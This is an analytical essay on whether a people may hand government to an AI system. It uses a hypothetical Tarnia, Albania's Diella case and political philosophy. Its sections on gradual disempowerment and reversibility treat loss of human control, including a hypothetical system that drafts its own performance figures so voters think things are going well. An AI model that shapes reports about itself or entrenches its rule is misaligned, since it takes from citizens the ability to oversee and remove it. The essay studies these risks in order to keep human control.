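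That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government had given no details of how people would supervise the system or prevent its manipulation.

The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement had. The two presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave the avatar part of his own speaking time in parliament because the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities. Parliament approved the government with 82 votes out of 140. According to Dnews' *Αλβανία*, opponents called Diella unconstitutional because it was neither human nor an Albanian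 citizen, and their parliamentary leader threw a copy of the constitution at Rama.

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers because only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank (NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025)). The Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that the decrees applied to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules that it could review. It also found that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions.

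The Court therefore never decided whether an AI system may be a minister. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. But the judges did describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data more quickly, with no legal personality and no seat in the cabinet. That makes its role close to advisory, well short of the power to award tenders that Rama had announced.

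The judges also set limits that would matter if Albania gave an AI system more to do. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), they held that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to public officials. The official who holds a power stays responsible for its use. Institutions must keep the system under human supervision and be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the outcome but thought the Court should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rules.

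Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have decided the main question against the government. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they argued a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, so it was more than a matter of image.

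The ruling gives Tarnia's opponents only limited support. The majority wrote that a tool cannot transfer public powers, but it was considering decrees under the existing constitution. Variant B changes the constitution itself, so a Tarnian court would have to explain why the people could not give those powers to a machine. The dissenters' argument is more useful against Variant B because it is about what the office of minister requires, and a system that cannot bear responsibility does not meet those requirements under any constitution. But their argument rests on Albanian law, and Tarnia might abolish the office of minister.

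Diella also illustrates how hard it can be to find out who holds power. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information-society agency developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By Diella's first anniversary, the agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders (ABC Color, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, 2026). The allegation does not show that Diella favoured any bidder, but it shows that the people who build and run software that replaces a minister still face the temptations a minister would.

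The system's change of role has caused a separate dispute about consent. The actor Anila Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to the assistant on e-Albania and is now suing the government for a million euros because it used them for a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Tarnians could have a similar complaint if they approved a system for one purpose and the government later used it for another.

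The appointment remains in force for now. In September 2026 Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had been the first country to introduce such an AI "instrument", which he said would make the State more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). "Instrument" fits the Court's description much better than "minister" does.

Bulgaria has avoided the question of whether a machine can hold office by making the AI council it set up in June 2026 purely advisory, so the government remains responsible for decisions. Such a council raises no serious difficulty under Article 25 as long as ministers can reject its advice.

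### Whether good results give a ruler authority

Rama defended Diella mainly by the results he expected from it. In an interview that Ta Nea quotes, he described Albania as a country of cousins, where it is hard to deal completely fairly, and pointed out that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. Tarnia's movement could make the same case for all of government. If the system cut corruption and waiting lists, whether anyone had elected it might seem like a technicality.

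Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power. People subject to the power of others have a complaint on grounds of freedom, equality and collective self-determination, even if the powerful treat them well. To answer that complaint fully, a ruler must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to rule. Proper procedures include reasons that people can understand, chances to challenge decisions, and a way to remove a ruler who persistently misbehaves.

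Lazar's example of missing authority comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health services wanted phone apps to help trace people whom a patient might have infected. The apps could work well only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that they made this decision for everyone, when the public health authorities of democracies should have made it. He sets aside whether they struck the right balance.

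A defender of the handover could accept all of this and reply that 60 per cent of Tarnian voters approved the AI system, whereas nobody voted for Google or Apple to decide health policy. Lazar thinks that authority over an important institution should come from the people it serves, and a referendum is an obvious way for them to grant that authority.

This is a good answer on the first day of the handover, but it is less convincing thirty years later, when many of the people living under the system have never had a vote on it. The referendum also does not supply the procedures that Lazar requires. In variant B, nobody could dismiss the system for persistent misconduct, however clearly its victims proved their case. Variant A allows dismissal, so it comes closer to meeting his standards, provided the system also explains its decisions and lets people challenge them.

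Lazar allows that the good a ruler does might sometimes outweigh these objections. A country facing famine might reasonably accept a system that could distribute food, even if nobody had properly authorised it. But this justification lasts only as long as the famine, so it cannot justify permanently barring the people from taking back control.

### How a State stops needing its citizens

Good results may also depend on the State's need for its people, which a handover removes. Kulveit and colleagues identify three ways States now depend on their people. Governments need taxes from citizens' work, so they have a reason to educate citizens and keep them healthy. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law.

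AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens' taxes. If machines did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order, and the authorities might be able to stop a protest before it began. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to understand their own rights.

The paper compares this with States that live on oil income. Such States do not need to tax their people heavily, so they can ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is plausible but has exceptions. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. Dependence on citizens is therefore not the only thing that keeps a government responsive. However, Norwegians can still vote their government out, which Tarnians could not do under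 variant B.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might not notice the change or suffer from it at first. They describe a State, almost exactly like variant D, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which elections continue. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. An oversight board might have to rely on more AI to check the answers.

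The same paper describes a process that could make the change difficult to reverse. When people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach it. For example, a young Tarnian who expects the system to run the treasury permanently would be unwise to spend four years learning to do it herself. The number of skilled people may therefore start to fall before the machines are good enough to replace them.

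### A right to leave that nobody can use

Suppose variant A requires the system to keep working for 12 months after parliament repeals the handover law, while people prepare to replace the system. As written, this is a generous right to leave.

Before the handover, 2,000 trained officials ran Tarnia's taxes, pensions, customs and treasury. Ten years later only 300 remain, because the others have retired or found different work. Tarnia needs at least 1,200 to keep essential services going. It can persuade 150 retired officials to return, for a total of 450. Anyone else it hires needs four years of training, and the civil service college can admit 300 students a year.

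If parliament repeals the law and the college opens its doors immediately, the number of trained officials would develop as follows, assuming that nobody leaves:

| Time after repeal | Trained officials | Share of the 1,200 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, when the system stops | 450 | 38 per cent |
| 4 years | 750 | 63 per cent |
| 5 years | 1,050 | 88 per cent |
| 6 years | 1,350 | 113 per cent |

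Tarnia would be short of officials for five years after the system stopped. Members of parliament would know this, so most would probably never vote for repeal, even if their constituents wanted it. The right to leave would still exist in law, but almost nobody could use it responsibly.

Extending the notice period to six years would avoid the collapse of services. However, a system that voters had rejected would then govern them for longer than most parliaments last, and it would still be in control while the country prepared to remove it. A better solution is to keep enough officials from the start. If Tarnia retained 1,050 officials and could recall 150 more, it would have the 1,200 it needs. If 5 per cent of the retained officials left each year, it would have to train only about 53 replacements a year. The retained officials would need real work, such as running one region's tax office,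 because people forget skills that they never use.

The movement might object that Tarnia would be paying a thousand people to do what the system does better. But paying them would keep Tarnia able to change course, and countries pay for armies in peacetime for a similar reason.

A stronger objection is that Tarnia might not need so many people. It could replace the rejected system with a different AI system that only advised ministers. With that help, 450 officials might manage, which would shorten the gap considerably. But unless ministers had people who could tell whether the new system's advice was sound, and Tarnia had a supplier independent of the old one, an AI system would still govern in practice.

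### Knowing, deciding and enforcing

The example shows that a people can have a legal right to end a handover but lack the practical power to do so. To use the right, they must be able to know how the system is governing, decide that it should stop, and enforce that decision. If they lose any one of these abilities, the right is useless. In Newfoundland, for instance, people could see how the commissioners governed, but they had no legislature through which to decide whether their rule should end.

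To know how the system governs, Tarnians need information that it does not control. If it compiles the unemployment figures and drafts the reports on its own performance, voters may think things are going well when they are not. An independent statistics office, journalists with access to official records, and auditors who can test the system would all help. To make decisions, Tarnians need a working parliament and fair elections, which the legal conditions for a reversible handover are meant to protect. To enforce those decisions, they need trained officials, control of the computers and bank accounts, and police who will obey parliament if the system gives them contrary orders.

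Under Variant A, Tarnians start with all three abilities. They remember how human government worked, parliament still sits, and most officials are still in their jobs. The danger is that they lose these abilities at different speeds. After fifteen years, parliament might still be able to repeal the law, even though nobody could run the treasury and few people could judge whether the system ran it well. A court that would have found the handover reversible on its first day might not find it reversible by then.

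Tarnia could guard against this by testing whether it can take back control from AI. Every two years, officials might run the tax system without AI for a month, and an independent auditor might report to parliament on what failed. If the test went badly, the law could require the government to hire and train more people, or to return some tasks to human control. The test would be inconvenient, but without it Tarnians might not discover that they were unable to govern themselves until they tried.

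In variant D, the legal position looks much better than the practical one. Ministers still hold all their offices, parliament can pass any law it likes and elections take place on time. Tarnians keep their full ability to decide, but they can no longer tell whether the system's decisions are good, or enforce a different one without bringing the ministries to a halt.

The Albanian judges' principles would offer only partial protection. They would keep each minister legally responsible for what the system did in her name, and a minister who expected to answer for its mistakes would have some reason to keep people who could check it. But she could be responsible for the system and still be unable to check it, and blaming her afterwards would not bring back the officials who had left. The requirement of human supervision would help more, if courts required supervisors to understand the decisions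 they approved.

Article 25 may give an opponent of variant D a better legal argument than self-determination does. The UN Human Rights Committee requires that elected representatives exercise power *in fact*, so a State can breach the article without abolishing its parliament if that parliament has become a formality. The Article 25 right also belongs to individuals. If Tarnia has accepted the Covenant's separate complaints procedure, one citizen could bring a case without proving that she speaks for a people or identifying the day on which that people lost control.

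A citizen would still have to show that her representatives no longer govern. Ministers have always relied on experts, and a health minister who follows her doctors' advice still governs if she could reject it and have someone carry out another policy. The citizen might prove, for instance, that no one in the finance ministry could prepare a different budget if the minister refused the system's. This is easiest to prove while some officials can still explain what the ministry used to be able to do.

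## Whom a majority can bind

In Tarnia's referendum, 60 per cent of voters would decide for the 40 per cent who voted no. They would also decide for the indigenous people in the highlands, and for Tarnians too young to vote or not yet born. Majorities do much the same whenever they pass a law, but it is less clear that they may do so when the decision settles who will make every later decision.

Philosophers argued about this long before self-determination was a legal right. Their arguments are not law, but they address whether a right to choose includes a right to stop choosing, which the legal texts leave open.

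### Grotius and Rousseau on giving a people away

Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625) helped found international law, thought a people could give up governing itself. In the chapter *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, he observed that Jewish and Roman law allowed a person to enter servitude to anyone he pleased. He asked why a people could not likewise transfer its sovereign rights to one or more rulers, "without reserving any portion to themselves".

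A people might have good reasons to surrender its self-determination, such as famine or the threat of destruction. Grotius's example was the Campanians, who surrendered their city of Capua, with its lands and temples, to Rome. He did not think the risks made such a surrender unlawful, because every form of government has imperfections and dangers. He held that a people may choose whichever form it likes, and that its will matters more than the merits of the form. Tarnia's movement could use nearly all of this argument.

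Grotius also held that those who set up a ruler keep control over him only if his power continues at their pleasure. He compared a people to a woman who chooses her husband and must then obey him. According to *Sovereignty* (2021), a chapter on his theory, the power a people transfers could be absolute or conditional, complete or partial, perpetual or temporary. On this scheme, variants A and B would both be lawful and differ only in their terms.

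The argument rests on the premises that a person may enter servitude and that a people may do whatever a person may do. International law now forbids slavery even if the slave agreed to it, and wives can divorce, so both of Grotius's comparisons count against him. A defender could drop them and rely only on the claim that a people's will decides, but would then have to explain whose will that is.

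In the chapter *Slavery* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau answered Grotius that a man who sells himself at least gets his keep, whereas a king gets his from his subjects. A people that gave itself to a king for nothing would be mad, and "madness creates no right". To the objection that a king provides peace, Rousseau replied that there is peace in dungeons too. This argument is weaker against an AI system than against a king. The system would need electricity and repairs, but it might give Tarnians far more than it cost them, so they would be selling their self-government rather than giving it away.

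Rousseau also considered an agreement empty if it gives one side absolute authority and requires unlimited obedience from the other, because a ruler who may demand everything owes his subjects nothing. This objection would apply to an automated system with unlimited power, but not to one bound by a bill of rights that somebody could enforce against it.

Rousseau's argument about children is the most useful one for Tarnia's opponents. Even if a man could give himself away, Rousseau argued, he could not give away his children, because their freedom belongs to them. Until they are old enough to decide, he may accept terms for their preservation and well-being, but he may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions. An arbitrary government would therefore be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and Rousseau added that such a government would no longer be arbitrary.

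He also asked what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answered that majority rule itself rests on an agreement, which everyone must have accepted at least once. No actual State began with a unanimous agreement, so a literal reading would make almost every law suspect. A more modest version is plausible, though. People have reason to accept losing a vote when there will be another, and those who lost in variant B would have no such reason.

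### Locke and Mill on what a person can transfer

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) relies on the rule that nobody can transfer more power than he has. In Locke's view, people have no arbitrary power over their own lives, which belong to God, so they cannot give anyone else such power by consent. A legislature gets its power from these people, so it cannot have more than they had. The argument applies to a group however often its members change, because combining people does not create a power that none of them has. Its weakness is the religious premise, which a court in a secular State could not adopt.

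Locke also thought that a legislature holds its power on trust from the people and may not transfer it to anyone else. On this view, Tarnia's government could not sign the treaty in variant C without asking the voters. The rule does not settle variant B, where the voters themselves act.

Like Rousseau, Locke denied that a father could bind his children by any agreement. He held that they become subject to a government by their own consent, which they may give tacitly by living in the country as adults. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule merely by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. This applies well to a young Tarnian who could escape the system only by leaving her family and language behind.

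John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) is secular. He held that we let people run their own lives because we respect their freedom. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his freedom after that one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Respect for freedom therefore gives us no reason to enforce the sale. Mill accepted that people must constantly agree to particular limits on their freedom, so his argument does not rule out ordinary contracts.

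This reasoning applies fairly well to a people. The best reason to respect Tarnia's referendum is that Tarnians should decide how to live together, and that reason does not support a clause that stops them from deciding. Mill also treated a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what they chose is good for them, or at least bearable. That evidence goes out of date even for one person, and it does so faster for an electorate, because the people who made the choice die and others who had no part in it take their place.

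### Whether it is still the same people

Grotius had a reply to arguments about later generations. Elsewhere in his book, he compared a people to a river, which remains the same although its water changes. States remain bound by treaties and debts after the politicians who agreed to them have died. If the Tarnian people of 2090 is the same people that voted for the system, it cannot object that someone else bound it.

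But if the later Tarnians are the same people as the voters, then in variants A and B that people has made a promise only to itself, because no other State is a party and the system is not a legal person to whom Tarnia could owe anything. A person who promises himself to give up smoking may release himself from the promise whenever he likes. Rousseau made this point about the people as a whole and concluded that no fundamental law could bind it. If the later Tarnians are a different people, the voters had no authority over them to give away.

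The movement therefore struggles to show that later Tarnians have a duty to keep the system, whichever way it describes them. Variant C is different because Tarnia makes a promise to a foreign State, which could object if Tarnia broke it. That State's interest would justify compensation for a broken contract more easily than it would justify permanent rule.

### The reply from precommitment

Tarnia's movement could answer that it does not need later voters to have a duty. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. He stays because of the ropes, not because of a promise. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means making it harder for oneself to give in to a foreseen failing.

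Constitutions seem to do the same for whole countries. A parliament may be tempted to jail its critics or postpone an election, so the founders barred it from restricting free speech or changing election dates. These rules all bind voters who never approved them. The movement can fairly object that if binding later voters were wrong in itself, no constitution would be legitimate, including the one under which Tarnia now elects its parliament.

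Thomas Jefferson came close to accepting that conclusion. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce but may not destroy or sell it. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, such as the land improvements or the independence their parents borrowed money for. He also feared disorder if all laws kept expiring.

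Madison was right that letting laws expire does more harm than keeping old ones. But Jefferson's calculation still shows how quickly the share of adults who consented falls. Suppose that the ages of Tarnia's adults are spread evenly between 18 and 80, that everyone lives to 80, and that turnout is again 70 per cent, so that 42 per cent of adults vote for the system. After thirty years, only about 22 per cent of living adults would have voted for it, after fifty years about 8 per cent, and after sixty-two years none. The same is true of any old constitution, so these figures alone are not a reason to reject variant B. They do mean that its authority could not continue to rest on the referendum.

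The story of Ulysses also fits variant B badly. He bound only himself, for a short voyage, against a danger he could describe, and his crew were there to untie him. Jon Elster, the theorist who made the story famous in political science, later doubted that it fits constitutions at all, stressing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the people who write them are usually trying to bind others.

Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, offered a better defence of constitutions in 1988. He argued that some rules that limit a majority also make majority decisions possible. Without fixed rules about who may vote and how to count the votes, nobody could find out what the majority wants. On this account, later voters can accept the rules they inherit because they need them to decide anything. This defence supports a ban on cancelling elections, but not a ban on ending rule by an AI system, since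 that would leave later voters with nothing to decide.

### Rules that are hard to change and rules nobody may change

Most entrenched rules are hard, but not impossible, to change. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. Americans have still amended it 27 times, including to abolish slavery and give women the vote, so a large and patient majority can change it.

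Under an unamendable clause, even a unanimous electorate must keep the rule or break with the constitution. Congress proposed such a clause, the Corwin Amendment, in March 1861 to try to prevent civil war. It would have barred any future amendment that allowed Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Congress could not know what later generations would think of the clause, which is a good reason to be wary of all such clauses.

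In borderline cases, reversible and irreversible handovers differ only in degree. The thirteen least populous American states have less than 5 per cent of the country's population and could together block any constitutional amendment. If Tarnia allowed repeal only with 99 per cent of the vote, its lawyers could call the handover reversible, but even a lasting majority could not reverse it. A court should ask whether later voters could realistically meet the threshold.

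What the clause protects also matters. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is unamendable and protects democracy and human dignity. It binds later Germans as firmly as variant B would bind later Tarnians, so a defender of variant B could accuse its critics of inconsistency. But Germans can still change their government, taxes, foreign policy and most of their constitution at any time, because the clause mainly preserves their ability to do so. This defence does not cover the clause's protection of Germany's division into states, since Germans could govern themselves well without it.

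### Kelsen and Loewenstein on democracy's enemies

If unamendable clauses are suspect, a democracy may have no lawful way to stop a majority from ending it. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who had drafted much of his country's 1920 constitution, accepted this in a 1932 essay, when Germany's Weimar Republic was near collapse. He thought that a democracy that tried to survive against the majority's will was no longer a democracy, and that democrats had to stay true to their principles even as democracy was failing.

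Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled to the United States, drew the opposite lesson in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He argued that fascists had used free speech and elections to destroy the system that guaranteed both. He approved of democracies that banned private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, and he was willing to suspend fundamental rights temporarily to save democracy.

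Events in Germany support Loewenstein more than Kelsen, but not completely. Hitler's party never won a majority in a free election. In March 1933 parliament voted 444 to 94 to let his cabinet make laws without it, after the police had arrested communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The law was due to expire after four years, but by then only one party sat in parliament, and it renewed the law. Kelsen had in mind a free majority choosing dictatorship, which is not what happened here. The renewal shows that an expiry date offers little protection when the new ruler controls the body that decides on renewal.

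Loewenstein's remedy is also dangerous, because a government that may ban its enemies can also decide who counts as an enemy. West Germany banned its Communist Party in 1956, after the party had lost all its seats in the federal parliament. Banning Tarnia's movement would be even harder to justify, because it uses no violence and many of its supporters would presumably accept a system that voters could remove.

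Kelsen's argument also helps variant B less than it seems to. He valued majority rule because it keeps the law in line with the wishes of as many people as possible. By that reasoning, Tarnia's majority may adopt the AI system, but a later majority must be able to remove it. Kelsen also thought some majority decisions should be open to review. He had designed Austria's constitutional court, which could strike down laws, and had sat on it as a judge. A Tarnian court could let the movement campaign and win, as Kelsen would require, and still refuse to enforce the ban on repeal.

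### How Germany's judges drew the line

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* comes closest to a judicial ruling on what a majority may give away. The case concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. Several citizens and members of parliament argued that the treaty left too little for German voters to decide. The judges let them base their challenge on the right to vote, because elections would lose their meaning if the elected parliament had too few powers.

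The judges distinguished the organs of the State from the people. Parliament and government may transfer powers to the European Union, but each transfer must be limited in scope and "in principle be revocable". They may not let the Union decide the extent of its own powers. Parliament must also keep overall responsibility for the budget and decide on each deployment of the army. By these standards, no German parliament could hand final political control to an AI system, even temporarily.

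The judges held that Germany could merge into a European federal state, which would be an irrevocable transfer of sovereignty, only on the basis of "the directly declared will of the German people". This part of the judgment helps Tarnia's movement because it means a people may do by its own vote what its representatives may not do for it. Variant B relies on such a vote.

But the judges had in mind rule by a federation in which Germans would vote. They wrote that it would have to be as democratic as a State, although they conceded that the German constitution could no longer ensure this once Germany had joined. They also stated that people cannot be subject to "a political authority that they cannot escape" and cannot influence on free and equal terms, a principle that variant B plainly contradicts. They based this principle on human dignity and described democracy as a system in which the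 losers of one election may win the next.

The judges did not decide whether the German people itself could abandon these principles by adopting a new constitution, because the case did not require an answer. They did raise the possibility that the universal nature of dignity, freedom and equality limits even that power. The judgment therefore does not quite reach variant B.

The Lisbon judgment's authority is limited in other ways too. The judges upheld the treaty and objected only to a German law that gave parliament too little say in how the Union would use its new powers. In *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, Schönberger (2009) complained that hardly any judgment in the court's history had an argument "so much at odds" with its result. The strictest passages did not block anything in the treaty, so nobody knows how firmly the judges would have applied them. In *Defending Sovereign Statehood Against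 Transforming the Union into a State*, Grimm (2009) traces the reasoning to the court's older premise that the Union is a confederation of sovereign States that support it. A Tarnian court could reject that view of Europe and still adopt the distinction between representatives and people, which Locke had drawn three centuries earlier.

### A smaller people within Tarnia

The highland people raises a problem that no national majority can solve. Suppose highlanders make up 2 per cent of voters and all vote against the system, but the referendum passes with 60 per cent of the vote because just over 61 per cent of other Tarnians support it. As citizens, the highlanders have lost a vote in which they had an equal share. But if they are also a people with their own right of self-determination, nobody has yet asked for their consent as a people.

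The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples gives them a right of self-determination, which includes autonomy in their internal and local affairs. Under Article 19, a State must consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before it adopts laws that may affect them. A referendum cannot meet this requirement, because it counts indigenous people as individual voters among all the others and bypasses their institutions.

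In October 1995, a few days before Quebec voted on sovereignty, the Crees of northern Quebec held their own referendum, which asked whether they consented, as a people, to Quebec's taking them and their territory out of Canada. About 96 per cent answered no. Quebec's voters then narrowly rejected sovereignty, so no court had to decide which vote counted. In its 1998 opinion, the Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged the concerns of indigenous peoples but found it unnecessary to explore them further.

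The principle is older than the declaration. In *On secondary acquisition of property by the act of man*, his chapter on transfers of sovereignty, Grotius held that a State may not transfer part of its people to another ruler unless that part agrees. This limited what a majority could do, even though he allowed a whole people to surrender itself. He had in mind a State that gives away one province and keeps the rest, whereas Tarnia would hand over everyone together. But the highlanders would face the same loss as such a province, imposed by voters who could not consent on their behalf.

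Tarnia's government has serious replies. The declaration does not bind States as a treaty does, and many governments interpret Article 19 as a duty to seek consent rather than a veto. The declaration also protects the territorial integrity of States, so the highlanders could not use it to break up Tarnia. Giving 2 per cent of the population a veto over the national constitution would also seem unfair to everyone else.

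But a refusal need not have that effect. Tarnia could leave the highlands out of the handover, so that highland institutions continued to run local affairs and human officials dealt with them on national matters. This would be awkward where the two systems met, for instance over water, roads or the army. If Tarnia could not exclude the highlands, the better view is that the government would need the highlanders' actual consent, because the handover would permanently end the self-government that the declaration recognises, a much greater loss than a new road or mine would cause.

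The Human Rights Committee has taken a similar approach to an indigenous people's own elections. In 2018 it found that Finland had breached Article 25 of the Civil and Political Covenant after a Finnish court added people to the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament against the wishes of the Sámi's own electoral bodies. The Committee interpreted the article in light of indigenous peoples' right to self-determination. If outsiders may not decide who votes in an indigenous people's elections, they presumably may not vote to make those elections pointless either.

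The highlanders' own leaders could not consent to everything either. A highland majority would also be deciding for dissenters and children, so its approval could bring the highlands into variant A more easily than into variant B.

### Applying the arguments to variant B

The referendum would have its strongest claim to consent if every adult in Tarnia voted for the system and for the ban on repeal, and the highland people approved both through its own institutions. There would be no dissenters, and nobody would have outvoted a smaller people. Rousseau's objection about children would remain, because a baby born the next morning would live under the system for eighty years without ever having a say in it.

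If Tarnians had no more children, that objection would disappear as well, leaving only Mill's argument that freedom gives no reason to hold people to a choice that ends their freedom. That argument may be enough, but it is more controversial, since some people think adults who know what they are doing should be able to bind themselves completely. A real Tarnia would have children, so a court would not need to settle that dispute.

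The argument from later generations must not also rule out votes like Alaska's for statehood. That vote bound the voters' descendants too, but those descendants can vote in the country that Alaska cannot leave. A majority may apparently decide which political community its children will belong to, provided that the children will have a share in governing it, which variant B would deny them.

A court that accepted this argument could begin with the wording of the ban. If the clause forbids repeal of the handover but not its own removal, parliament and the voters could first remove the clause by constitutional amendment and then repeal the handover. Judges often prefer an interpretation that avoids a conflict, and this one would turn an absolute ban into a demanding two-stage procedure. If the clause also forbids its own removal, the court would have to refuse to apply it.

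The movement could also give up the ban and ask for a fixed term. The law might let the system govern for fifteen years and then stop unless a new referendum renewed its mandate. People who were under eighteen at the first vote would be old enough to vote by the next referendum or within a few years of it. The movement would get much of the stability it wants, since no single unpopular decision could bring the system down, but its supporters would have to win again under a procedure the system did not control. The law would also have to keep enough trained officials employed throughout the term to take over after a no vote.
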